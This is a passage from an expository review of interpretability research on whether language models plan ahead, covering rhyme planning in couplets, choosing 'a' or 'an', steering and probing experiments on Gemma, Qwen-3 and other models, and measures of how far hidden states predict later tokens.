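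Maar and colleagues found further evidence in a single feature of Gemma2 9B. They identified it with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the residual stream into features much as a transcoder does for an MLP. The feature is active on words that rhyme with *night*. In couplets with that rhyme, it is also active on the newline after the first line but not on the newline after the second. Both lines end in *-ight*, so the feature should be active on both newlines if they only carried the sound of the preceding word. It therefore seems to depend on whether a rhyme is still to come. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not show this newline pattern, which is consistent with newline steering having no effect on that model.

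Maar and colleagues also studied how Gemma2 9B uses the stored rhyme. They steered at the newline and recorded the outputs of two attention heads, L30H3 and L31H15, while the model wrote the second line. In four couplets, inserting only these outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turned the rhyme information into predictions of particular words. The two heads attended to the last word and the newline throughout the second line, but they usually had a substantial effect only towards its end. Gemma2 9B resembles Qwen-3 in this respect, although it has an additional copy of the rhyme.

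Even Gemma3 27B can get the rhyme from the last word as well as from the line break. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only one of the two, the model still rhymed and planned well, although it did best with both available. When they blocked both, it could no longer complete the couplets well.

This is compatible with Ma and Rui's account, in which later tokens get the rhyme mainly from the newline. Their patch leaves a misleading rhyme at the newline, while blocking attention to the newline removes it as a source, so the heads can attend to the last word instead. The newline is probably the main source in normal operation, with the last word as a fallback.

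### Do the words before the rhyme lead up to it?

An effect on the rhyme does not show whether the model prepared for it. Maar and colleagues tested for preparation by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply a new last word. In one couplet, the first line ends in *brick* and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". After the deletion, the model receives only "And stood for years, enduring every". The first line can no longer supply the rhyme, so if the model produces *trick* or another word ending in *-ick* unusually often, the words before the gap must favour that ending.

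For comparison, the researchers calculated how often the regenerated word belonged to one of the other rhyme families, and all 23 models chose the original family more often. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to theirs, so steering had changed more than the last word. For example, after a first line ending in *wing*, Gemma2 9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards *-ight* it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

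These results, together with similar ones on the choice between *a* and *an*, are the main reason Maar and colleagues call planning universal. Two things limit what the test shows. First, a line's subject may make an ending likely even if the model never planned a rhyme. A couplet about the night sky, for example, is likely to mention stars, which make *light* a likely last word. The steered lines reduce this problem because their first lines belong to a different rhyme family. They don't remove it, since a vector averaged over lines that end in *night*, *light* and *bright* may carry some meaning as well as sound. Second, beating chance is a weak requirement. It can show that the words lead up to the rhyme to some degree, but a model might do it by preparing only the last few words.

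In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the normal second line and the line written under steering, then had the model finish each while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line, but it did so about equally often from both. When they switched off the steering, the model finished the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

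Steering changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than it would have from random sampling alone. But the changed words did not make the new rhyme noticeably easier to reach. Maar and colleagues also counted how often steering changes the most likely next word within the line. For the same reason, a high count is not enough to conclude that the new words prepare for the rhyme.

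### Why the two tests can disagree

The two tests differ mainly in whether the model still has access to the rhyme when it chooses the last word. In Hanna and Ameisen's test it does, because the first line and the steering are both present. A model that looks up the rhyme near the end can then complete almost any line, which makes a small amount of preparation hard to detect. Maar and colleagues remove that access, so any remaining preference for the rhyme has to come from the words in the second line.

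Suppose a line's wording raises the chance of an *-ight* ending from 2% to 8% when the model is given nothing else. The regeneration test would easily detect this fourfold increase. If the model can also look up the rhyme and succeeds 40% of the time from any line, the same wording might improve its success by only a few points, and the second test could easily miss it.

Hanna and Ameisen also found a mechanism by which a model would pass the regeneration test without planning a whole line. In a minority of couplets, a feature for the rhyme word was active shortly before the word itself. For example, a "night" feature was active just before the phrase "in the night". Such features might help the model write the short phrase that leads into the rhyme. If we remove *night* from a line ending in "in the night", the remaining words still make *night* fairly likely. This mechanism may explain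 some of the positive results from Maar and colleagues, although they did not measure how far before the rhyme the preparation begins.

Both results can therefore be right. Qwen-3 models may prepare slightly for a rhyme, mostly near the end of the line, without choosing a word at the start and building the line around it. Neither team ran the other's test on the same lines, so it is uncertain how much of the disagreement comes from the tests and how much from differences in models and steering methods. Hanna and Ameisen describe the results for the 8B and 14B models as moving in the right direction, so larger Qwen models might show clearer preparation.

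Among open models, Gemma3 27B has the best evidence of rhyme planning similar to Claude's. Ma and Rui show that changing the rhyme represented at the line break affects how the next line ends, but they did not test whether the words in between suit the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested this and got similar planning scores whether they steered at the newline or the last word. Together, the two papers provide evidence that the model stores the rhyme and that the stored rhyme affects the rest of the line, subject to the reservations about the regeneration test.

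### Planning a sound or planning a word

In the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, injecting features for one word at the line break usually made the next line end in that word. The experiments on open models mostly count any word from the right rhyme family as a success. A model could therefore succeed by storing a sound like *-ight* and choosing between *night*, *light* and *sight* only at the end of the line.

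Maar and colleagues tried to control the specific rhyme word in the two models that respond to newline steering. They gave the models the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and steered towards either *night* or *light*. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families.

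Both words have the same rhyme, so sound can't account for these changes. The line break must hold other information that affects the choice of word, which could be a planned word or only a theme that suits one word better. The researchers built the vectors from a few first lines that strongly suggested *night* or *light*, so the vectors probably carried some of those lines' subject matter. The researchers speculate that planning for specific words emerges in larger models. The two results are consistent with this idea, but they come from different model generations and a single test line.

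### A later test on small models

Jacopin looked for planning at the newline in four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin first injected transcoder features for a chosen word, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude. Under the full intervention on Gemma 2 2B, which also suppressed the original rhyme, the injected word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention did not redirect the rhyme at the end. A very strong intervention at the line break can therefore affect only the next token. Such an effect does not explain the results for Claude, where the injected word appeared at the end of the line.

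Those features might not have been the ones that represent a plan, so Jacopin also ran a patching test that doesn't depend on features. The poems in each pair differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin copied the newline's activations at every layer from one poem into the other. Of 1,260 lines written by Gemma 2 2B, 11 took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect in about 1.4% of lines.

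The newline activations of the two poems differed measurably, so the newline carried some information about the third line's last word. The model did not use that information for the rhyme, as Ma and Rui had found in most of their models. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on how far the finding about Claude generalises, and does not claim to have shown that the small models improvise.

This agrees with the earlier papers, neither of which found an important role for the line break in models this small. The patching test changed only the newline, so it has no bearing on the results for the first line's last word. Across all of these experiments, Gemma2 9B is the smallest model in which intervening at the line break reliably changes the rhyme.

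## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

A plan for a rhyme can span a whole line, and it is hard to tell how much the words along the way prepare for it. The English indefinite article allows a much simpler test of planning. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a language model must write *a* or *an* before the noun, and the correct article depends on whether it is going to write *bookkeeper* or *accountant*.

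Hanna and Ameisen gave this task to the Qwen-3 models they also tested on couplets. It fits their definition of planning well, with *accountant* as the goal word and *an* as the context that leads up to it. The goal word comes only two tokens later, the shortest distance the definition allows, so success is only weak evidence of planning depth. But the task is easy to score because the preparation is a single word that is either right or wrong.

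### Recall by model size

The test used descriptions of 108 professions and 350 other nouns. Of these 458 nouns, 353 take *a* and 105 take *an*. Each prompt began with one completed example because without one, the models often continued with something other than an article.

A model that always wrote *a* would be right in 77% of cases without considering the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. Recall of *an* is the share of nouns requiring *an* for which the model wrote it. Every model's recall of *a* was above 0.8, but this is uninformative because a model with no information about the coming noun would also do best by guessing *a*.

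A second test uses 360 small subtraction problems. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write *is*, because the number that follows is 1. *Are* is the more common answer, so the informative problems are those that require *is*.

| Qwen-3 model | Recall of *an* | Recall of *is* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero | Mostly fails |
| 4B | Intermediate | Just below chance |
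| 8B | Higher than 4B | Perfect |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Perfect |

A third test used Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) should continue with *el pulpo*, the octopus. Recall of the feminine *la* improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not good enough at Spanish. Part of the difficulty may also be that the features they did find for the upcoming noun responded to the English word, which has no gender.

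Training matters as well as size. The base versions of the models had somewhat better recall of *an* from 1.7B upwards, but none reached high recall of *is*. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the article task resembles ordinary text, while instruction training heavily emphasizes arithmetic. The sizes in the table therefore apply to these tasks and this training, and could well differ for another model family.

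### Small models know the answer

A small model might fail because it can't name someone who handles financial records, or because it can't subtract. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article or verb and let the model continue. Given the article, the models above 4B wrote the intended noun more than 80% of the time, and the smaller ones did moderately well. Every model always wrote the right number when given the verb.

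Even after writing the wrong verb, the small models also almost always wrote the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result did not influence the verb. We would expect this from a model that works out the number only when it has to write it.

Another possible explanation is that the small models link verb and number only weakly, in which case an early representation of the number would not have helped them. The 14B and 32B models were much less accurate after the wrong verb. Given *is*, they tended to write 1 whatever the subtraction required. The small models did not adjust the number to match the verb they were given. The check rules out poor arithmetic as the cause, but it can't distinguish a failure to plan from a failure to apply the grammar.

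### From "accountant" to "an"

In the feature circuit for Qwen-3 14B, all the steps take place at the word *is*, the last token of the prompt. The description activates features for *accountant*. These activate features that promote the beginning of that word, and those activate features that promote the article *an*. Like the "green" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "accountant" features represent their word wherever it occurs, not only in planning.

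To test the circuit on all the nouns, Hanna and Ameisen needed to find such features automatically. They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on *is* and met one of two conditions: it made the planned word or its beginning more likely, or the planned word appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most.

The researchers set a model's planning features to zero in cases where it had chosen the right article. This lowered the probability of *an* where *an* was correct, and barely affected *a*. When a model had chosen the wrong article, they raised the features to five times their normal values, which sharply increased the probability of *an*, slightly more so in the larger models. Zeroing random active features occasionally did some harm too, but boosting random features did not help, so the boosting results are the more specific evidence.

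The lack of any effect on *a* makes sense if *a* is the default, because the model then needs no information about *therapist* to get the article right in *a therapist*. Even if the model represents *therapist* early in the same way as *accountant*, only the representation of *accountant* counts as a plan under the definition, because only that one changes the preceding word.

Even for *an*, the planning features accounted for a fairly small share of the prompt's total influence on the output. Hanna and Ameisen expected this, since much of the computation probably goes into recognising that an article should come next.

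The subtraction problems gave similar results, and the interventions had effects only where *is* was correct. Features for the planned number were most common when the number was 1 and less common when it was 2 or 3. Qwen-3 may lack such features for larger numbers, or the transcoders may have missed them. In Spanish the interventions had little effect, mainly because there were few planning features to change.

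### Partly formed mechanisms in the 4B and 8B models

The fivefold boost also worked in the 4B and 8B models, on nouns for which they had wrongly written *a*. These models therefore already have a working connection from the noun to the article. To find out why they so often fail to use it, Hanna and Ameisen counted the active planning features on nouns that take *an*:

| Qwen-3 model | When it writes *an* | When it wrongly writes *a* |
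|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | (never happens) | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | Many | Clearly fewer |
| 14B | Many | Slightly fewer |

Hanna and Ameisen call the mechanism in the 4B and 8B models nascent, meaning its parts exist but the model doesn't activate them reliably. The feature counts alone would be weak evidence for this, because a familiar noun might both have more features and be easier to get right. Activating the same features more strongly corrected the error, which makes the case much stronger. But a fivefold boost is far outside the normal range, and it could compensate for a weak connection further along. They did not test whether those later connections are also weaker in the smaller models.

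They suggest two reasons why training might leave such a mechanism unfinished. The first is that preparing for a later word is hard to learn, because each kind of preparation needs its own mechanism, and a model may first exhaust easier ways to improve its predictions. The second is that ordinary pretraining never makes a model continue from its own mistakes. If the model predicts *a* before *accountant*, the training text still supplies *an*. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output would make it continue from its mistakes, so it might put more pressure on models to plan. They did not test either idea.

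### Does the noun feature just raise "an"?

One objection is that the network needs no separate step to get from the noun to the article. Every feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and the "accountant" vector might point partly in the direction that makes *an* more likely. If another part of the network made both articles likely whenever one was due, this small effect would be enough to select *an*. The representation of *accountant* would still have caused *an*, so the definition would arguably still be met, but the mechanism would only be an association between two outputs.

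Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while freezing all others, so that the change could affect the output only directly. Zeroing the planning features then did much less damage, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. For the article task, this is convincing evidence that most of the effect in the normal circuit passes through later features, such as those that promote *an*.

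Direct changes were also fairly ineffective on the subtraction problems, though less so than for articles. Direct effects matter even more in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English uses *loaf* in "one loaf of bread". The noun determines which measure word is right. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that required different measure words, then replaced the features for the coming noun with those from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52.2% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Direct effects alone were about half as large. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun feature promotes both.

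The researchers also boosted the planning features from the article task in the middle of simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put *a* or *an* in front of it. This is further evidence that the noun features do not promote articles by themselves. A model can therefore represent a noun strongly without preparing for it. The preparation seems to depend on a context where an article is already expected.

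### Is "an accountant" a stored phrase?

Another objection is that the model treats *an accountant* as a single unit that spans several tokens. Writing *an* would then be like writing the first half of a long word, which wouldn't count as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the model has to calculate the number first. That is fair, but *there is 1* is not a rare string, and the answer to the previous objection was also weaker for this task.

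Invented words provide a better test, because a model can't have stored a phrase containing a word it has never seen. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) used invented words to test Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B. They first trained a linear classifier to separate words that follow *a* from words that follow *an*, using the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) of regular words such as *banana* and *apple*. The classifier then correctly sorted nearly all the exceptions, including *hour* and *university*, so it wasn't relying on the first letter.

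If **d** is the direction the classifier found, scaled to length 1, and **z** is a random vector that resembles a real word's embedding, an invented word has the embedding

**z** − (**z**·**d**)**d** + α**d**.

The first two terms remove the component of **z** along **d**, and the last adds a chosen amount α. Kim and Lee asked each model to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" with the invented word as the noun. The models almost always chose *a* when α had the value typical of words that follow *a*, and mostly chose *an* when it had the value typical of words that follow *an*.

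So these models apply something like a general rule, and stored phrases can't be the whole explanation. But the prompt already contained the invented word, so the models only had to copy it, whereas Qwen-3 had to come up with *accountant* from a description. The result makes the stored-phrase objection less plausible for Qwen-3 but doesn't test it in that model.

Models may also rely more on memory where the grammar is more complicated. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied German definite articles, which depend on both gender and case. They adjusted models' weights to swap the article for one combination of gender and case, and this often changed the article for unrelated combinations too. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations. The study is a reason not to assume that a rule found for *a* and *an* extends to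 agreement in general, though it doesn't test planning, because its models could see the words after the article.

### Smaller models that write "an" correctly

Kim and Lee also looked at ordinary Wikipedia text. They trained a linear map from the activations at the token just before the article to the activations at the article, where the model predicts the next word. In the late layers, that word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. In Llama-3.3-70B the figure was 81.8%, compared with 45.1% when they used random tokens instead of articles.

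They then ran the map in reverse to find the direction in the activations before the article that corresponds to **d**. Moving the activations along this direction to the average value for the other article changed the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer, and in 86.1% of cases in the 70B model. The same method succeeded in 74.9% of cases in French, for the choice between *le* or *la* and *l'*, and in 66.3% of cases in Italian, for the choice between *un* and *uno*.

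Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the next word and use its sound to choose the article. The forecast is well supported, but its role in choosing the article is less certain because the steering worked only in the final layers, where the activations may already contain that choice. The choice of article is a good clue to how the next word begins, so the map may have learned to use it. Running the map in reverse would then partly change the article directly rather than through the forecast. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism through an auxiliary probe and did not identify the exact computation.

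Kim and Lee's results do show that the complete failure of the two smallest Qwen-3 models isn't typical of all models that small. Gemma-3-1B wrote *an* correctly in tens of thousands of Wikipedia passages. However, Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so their results don't show how often it fails. The word after the article also didn't have to be a noun, and many of those words were probably easier to predict than a noun the model has to work out from a description.

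### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested article choice in the 23 models they had steered between rhymes. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as *eye* and *heart*, and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. They built steering vectors from the two sets of questions, as they had for rhymes, and added them at one position near the end of the question, usually the last word.

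Steering from *eye* towards *heart* made *an* less common and *a* more common, and the effect was in the expected direction in all 23 models. The target noun also appeared more often, but it reached only a fraction of its usual frequency on questions that strongly suggested the other noun. Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is probably spread over several positions and layers. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either *elephant* or *whale* could answer.

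They treat the change of article as backward planning. But every question in one set leads to *an* and every question in the other to *a*, so the vector may carry the article as well as the noun. If so, the article could change without any influence from the noun. The Qwen-3 experiments give stronger evidence that the noun influences the article, because they started from features for the noun and traced the path to the article.

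A smaller test on Gemma3 27B comes closer to separating the two. It used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that began "Now there". Maar and colleagues steered at the question mark:

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *is 1* | *are 3* | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| *are 3* | *is 1* | 9.4% | 9.0% |

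In the first row, the verb often changed but the number never did, as expected if the vector acted only on the verb. The second row gives more support for planning. On the question about the keys, steering produced *is* in 93% of cases and 1 in 58%. When the researchers put *is* into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote 1, so the verb alone can't have changed the number, and the vector must have altered something about the answer itself. But there were only ten test questions for each answer, so the question about the keys could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

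Answering questions and rhyming also seem to use different components. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme contribute little to answering questions, and a head in a later layer contributes more.

### Steering towards planned words in prose

Choosing an article involves preparing only one word ahead. To look for slightly longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen returned to features that had been active shortly before some rhymes in the couplets, such as the "night" feature before *in the night*. They boosted these features to three, five or seven times their normal values while the models continued fragments of children's stories that gave no particular reason to plan for those words.

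A continuation had to meet three conditions: it contained the target word, it was coherent up to that point, and the words before the target had changed to suit it. Claude judged coherence, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The researchers themselves judged whether the earlier words had changed to suit the target.

In one story, a girl named Mia saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, the model wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to *recurring dream* or *American dream*. In other cases the model inserted the word where it didn't fit, or wrote only that word.

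Larger models more often wrote the target word and more often adapted the words before it, but their continuations were no more coherent than those of the smaller models. Even the 14B model, which did best, met all three conditions in only about 10% of its continuations. The results also depended on the strength of the boost.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may plan for a word by promoting short phrases that end in it, though they say they are rather uncertain. The objection that a model is recalling a stored phrase rather than planning is harder to answer here than for articles, because *in the night* and *American dream* are the kind of phrase a model would have stored.

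## How far ahead hidden states reach in ordinary text and step-by-step reasoning

A language model has to take account of a later word when it writes a rhyme or chooses between "a" and "an". Most text doesn't require this, and a model can often write a good sentence by choosing one suitable word after another. Studies of ordinary text therefore tend to examine more broadly how much the hidden state at one position (the vector in the residual stream after a given layer) reveals about later tokens.

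### Predicting later tokens from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether hidden states in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, contain information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead to "New", the next token, but it might also contain information about "York" and "City".

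They tried linear maps from the hidden state to the later token. They also copied the hidden state from "in" to the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and checked whether the model went on to write "New York City". Because a handwritten prompt may be poor at bringing out the information, they also trained a prompt for each layer, made of ten artificial token vectors. They adjusted these vectors until the model reproduced the original continuation from the copied state as well as possible.

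With the trained prompt, the model correctly predicted the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs and about 25% for linear maps from the same layer. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last layer. The method predicted the token after next correctly in 26% of cases when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and in 95% of cases when that confidence was above 90%.

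The 48% figure somewhat overstates what a single hidden state contains. When the researchers tested for "York", they gave the transplanted run the correct token "New", so the model could also use its general knowledge of what follows "New". They also sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. But accuracy on multi-token names was no higher, at 44%, so the effect doesn't come only from familiar names.

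Pal and colleagues did not describe this as planning. Their experiments also don't show planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, since they don't test whether a representation of "York" helps the model write "New".

### Preparing for later tokens or leaving useful traces

A hidden state could contain information about later tokens for two different reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes information that is useless at the current position but will help at later ones. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs to predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

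A probe could succeed in either case, so the researchers compared two ways of training a model. During training, a transformer predicts every token of a passage, and each prediction has its own error. Attention lets later positions read from earlier ones, so the error at the twentieth token depends partly on what the network computed at the fifth. Let *θᵢ* stand for the weights as the network uses them at position *i*, and *ℓⱼ* for the error at position *j*. Ordinary training follows the gradient

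Σ ∂*ℓⱼ*/∂*θᵢ*, summed over all pairs with *j* ≥ *i*.

The terms with *j* > *i* train the network to compute things that only help later. Myopic training leaves these terms out, so each position learns to compute only what helps its own prediction, although later positions can still read the result. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in error the myopia gap. The gap shows how much pre-caching matters for the task, and when it is small, breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

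An artificial task was used to check that ordinary training produces pre-caching when a task calls for it. At each position, the network receives a random number *x* and a switch. It has to return *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous positions if the switch is on. A small two-layer network can do this well if it computes sin(10*x*) at every position in advance, even though the value has no use there. Computing all ten sines at once when the switch comes on is much harder.

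These are the errors after each kind of training, on a scale where a network that always returns zero scores 1.26:

| How often the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

With the switch on 1% of the time, any given sine has only a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of being needed. The ordinary network's error was still less than a tenth of the myopic network's. Linear probes recovered the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the ten earlier numbers after the second. The probes could not have computed these sines themselves, because *x* and sin(10*x*) are almost uncorrelated.

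In ordinary language, the researchers found much less pre-caching. They conclude that small models such as GPT-2 mostly leave breadcrumbs, and that predicting the next token well conflicts little with helping later predictions. But pre-caching increased with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. Hanna and Ameisen found the same trend for articles in Qwen-3, though a model with 2.8 billion parameters is still small.

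The myopia gap does not measure planning directly, because a model can prepare for later work, such as by storing a sine, without representing a future output. Some planning would also leave no gap. When Qwen-3 represents *accountant* at the word *is*, that helps it choose the next token, *an*, so myopic training would reward the representation too. The comparison is more informative for cases like the rhyme that Gemma-3-27B stores at the line break, which probably contributes little to the first word of the next line. Even then, a small gap shows only that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, and a particular model might still do some.

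### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

To test whether their results from probing for rhymes were unusual, Ma and Rui ran the same kind of probe on ordinary text. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and had three models continue them, always choosing the most likely token. For each layer and each distance, they trained a linear probe to predict the token the model would write that many positions later. They counted a prediction as correct if that token was among the probe's top five.

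Probe accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was indistinguishable from the accuracy of a baseline based only on token frequency, at every layer of all three models. Probes did far better on the rhyme words in the couplets, which were about as far ahead. Models therefore don't routinely carry readable information about the eighth token ahead, and the rhyme probes had detected something specific to couplets.

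This was a sensible control, but it sets only a rough limit on how far ahead models look in ordinary text. The couplet probe had to predict the rhyme word wherever it fell, while the probe on ordinary text had to predict the token exactly eight positions later. If a model has selected a word but not its exact position, the second probe will often be wrong. Its accuracy is also averaged over all positions, so plans that form at only a few of them would hardly affect it. The gap between the linear maps and the trained prompts in *Future Lens* suggests that a linear probe may also miss information in the hidden state.

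### Properties of a whole response

A probe that predicts a property of the whole response can avoid the problem of exact timing. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues found that early hidden states predicted features of a response such as its reasoning steps. Pochinkov (2025) tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from models' hidden states just before they began writing it. Both treated successful prediction as evidence of planning.

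Hanna and Ameisen's story experiment, described earlier, repeated one of Dong and colleagues' tests. It replaced the hidden states at every layer for the prompt's last token with those from another prompt, so the other prompt determined the first token of the new sentence. Even so, the animal changed to any other animal in fewer than 30% of cases.

The probe's F1 score was close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but below 0.5 for the other Qwen models. Llama-3 8B, the only model that both teams studied, responded to the replacement more than the others did, so it may have been a relatively favourable case for Dong and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen accept that a plan spread over several positions would survive a change to one of them, although the generic wording before the animal is still evidence against planning.

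A probe may also predict a general property of the response from information already in the prompt. For example, a request for a story about a farm makes some animals likely before the model has computed anything about its response. Researchers can rule this out only by comparing the probe with one given the prompt alone, or by changing the supposed plan and checking whether the response changes.

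### Information shared between present and future states

The score of a probe also depends on how hard its target is. If a later token is always the same, a probe will predict it perfectly, although the hidden state tells us nothing about it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, give a version of this example and use mutual information instead. For two variables *A* and *B*, this is

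*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose that each has two equally common values. If they always match, they share 1 bit of information. If they match 90% of the time, they share about 0.53 bits, and if they match only half the time, they share none.

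This formula requires counting how often each pair of values occurs, which is impossible for hidden states with thousands of numbers. The researchers therefore trained a compressor, a VQ-VAE, to replace a whole block of activations with one entry from a short list of codes. It learns the list by trying to reconstruct the activations from the code alone. The researchers used one of 256 codes to represent everything the model had computed on the prompt below its last layer, and one of 64 codes to represent the last-layer state from which the model chose a later token. They divided each result by the largest value in the same experiment, so the results show how the amount of information changes with distance but not its absolute size.

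They trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on each task. One version learned to predict the next token as usual. Another had extra output heads and learned to predict several tokens at once. This strengthens the training incentive to prepare for later tokens, whereas the myopic training of Wu and colleagues weakens it.

The grammar task used an artificial language whose rules build sentences of 16 to 67 symbols. The information shared between the prompt's code and later states fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth symbol after the first. Training on several tokens slowed the decline only slightly. A model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid fall.

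In the path-finding task, by contrast, the prompt's code shared a good deal of information with the states for later nodes. Each graph had two correct paths from a fixed start to a fixed goal, plus decoys that led elsewhere. The paths had two intermediate nodes in the short version of the task and four in the long one. In the short version, the code shared more information with the state for the second intermediate node than with the state for the first.

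Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as the tree-climbing transformer does, but the design of the graphs may also explain the result. In the short version, the goal has only two edges, while the start has at least four, two of which lead to decoys. The model can therefore narrow down the last intermediate node with a single lookup, without finding a path.

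### Information about the path not taken

The two correct paths, which had no intermediate nodes in common, also let the researchers test whether a model that writes one of them represents the other. They divided the information that the prompt's code shared with the unused correct path by the information it shared with a decoy.

| Task and training | Unused path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
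| Short, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt lists the decoys' edges too, so if the model had merely copied edges into its hidden states, there would be no obvious reason for the unused correct path to stand out. A ratio above 1 therefore suggests that the model distinguishes, at least to some extent, routes that reach the goal from routes that don't. It doesn't establish that the model searches, because nobody tested whether the unused path influences its choice.

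The fall from about 7 to below 2 is hard to interpret. For short paths, the researchers gave each complete path a single code. For long paths, they calculated the information for each node separately and averaged the results. The longer task may well be harder to represent, but this change in method could explain some of the difference.

For natural text, the researchers instead measured how much information earlier computations share with the state that determines the next token. They trained an eight-layer model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and divided the preceding text into blocks of 16 tokens. The last layers and the most recent block shared the most information with that state, and most of the recent block's contribution came from its final token. Earlier blocks remained somewhat informative. The model therefore relies mainly on recent computation, but these results don't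 measure how far ahead it plans in natural text.

The compression could discard a plan. In the short path-finding task, it reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the typical reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. The researchers' method correctly ranked artificial test cases for which they knew the true amount of shared information. But shared information is a correlation, and they say it doesn't measure planning directly. The grammar allows many choices for later symbols, which could make the shared information fall with distance in any model. In path-finding, the prompt largely determines the answer.

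### The horizon in written reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer a difficult question. A model might plan the whole argument in its activations and then write it down, or it might work out each step only when it gets there. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested for this with probes at every position of the reasoning. (This is a different Xu from the first author of *The Depth Ceiling*.)

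Their probe, called Tele-Lens, changes a hidden state **h** and then applies the matrix *L* that the model normally uses to turn its final vectors into logits:

softmax(*g*((**h** + **e**ₖ)*A*) *B* *L*).

Here *A* and *B* are learned matrices that pass the vector through a 256-dimensional bottleneck, *g* is a simple nonlinear function, and **e**ₖ specifies how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. The researchers trained separate probes for each layer to predict the next eight tokens and the final answer. They also predicted the total length of the reasoning, using a different output stage.

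They used twelve tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems each. Three tasks require an explicit procedure: counting whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times (Parity), deciding whether two nodes lie in the same cycle (Cycle), and finding the largest sum of a subsequence. Five involve mathematics or logic in a less regular form, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. Every task had a fixed set of possible answers, so a single token could identify each answer.

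The main model was Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the tasks by reinforcement learning. It learned to reason in a little over 1,000 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3. They treat the smaller model's planning as an upper bound, because it was trained on the tasks and reasons more decisively. That bound may hold for similar models, but a much larger model with the same training could plan further ahead.

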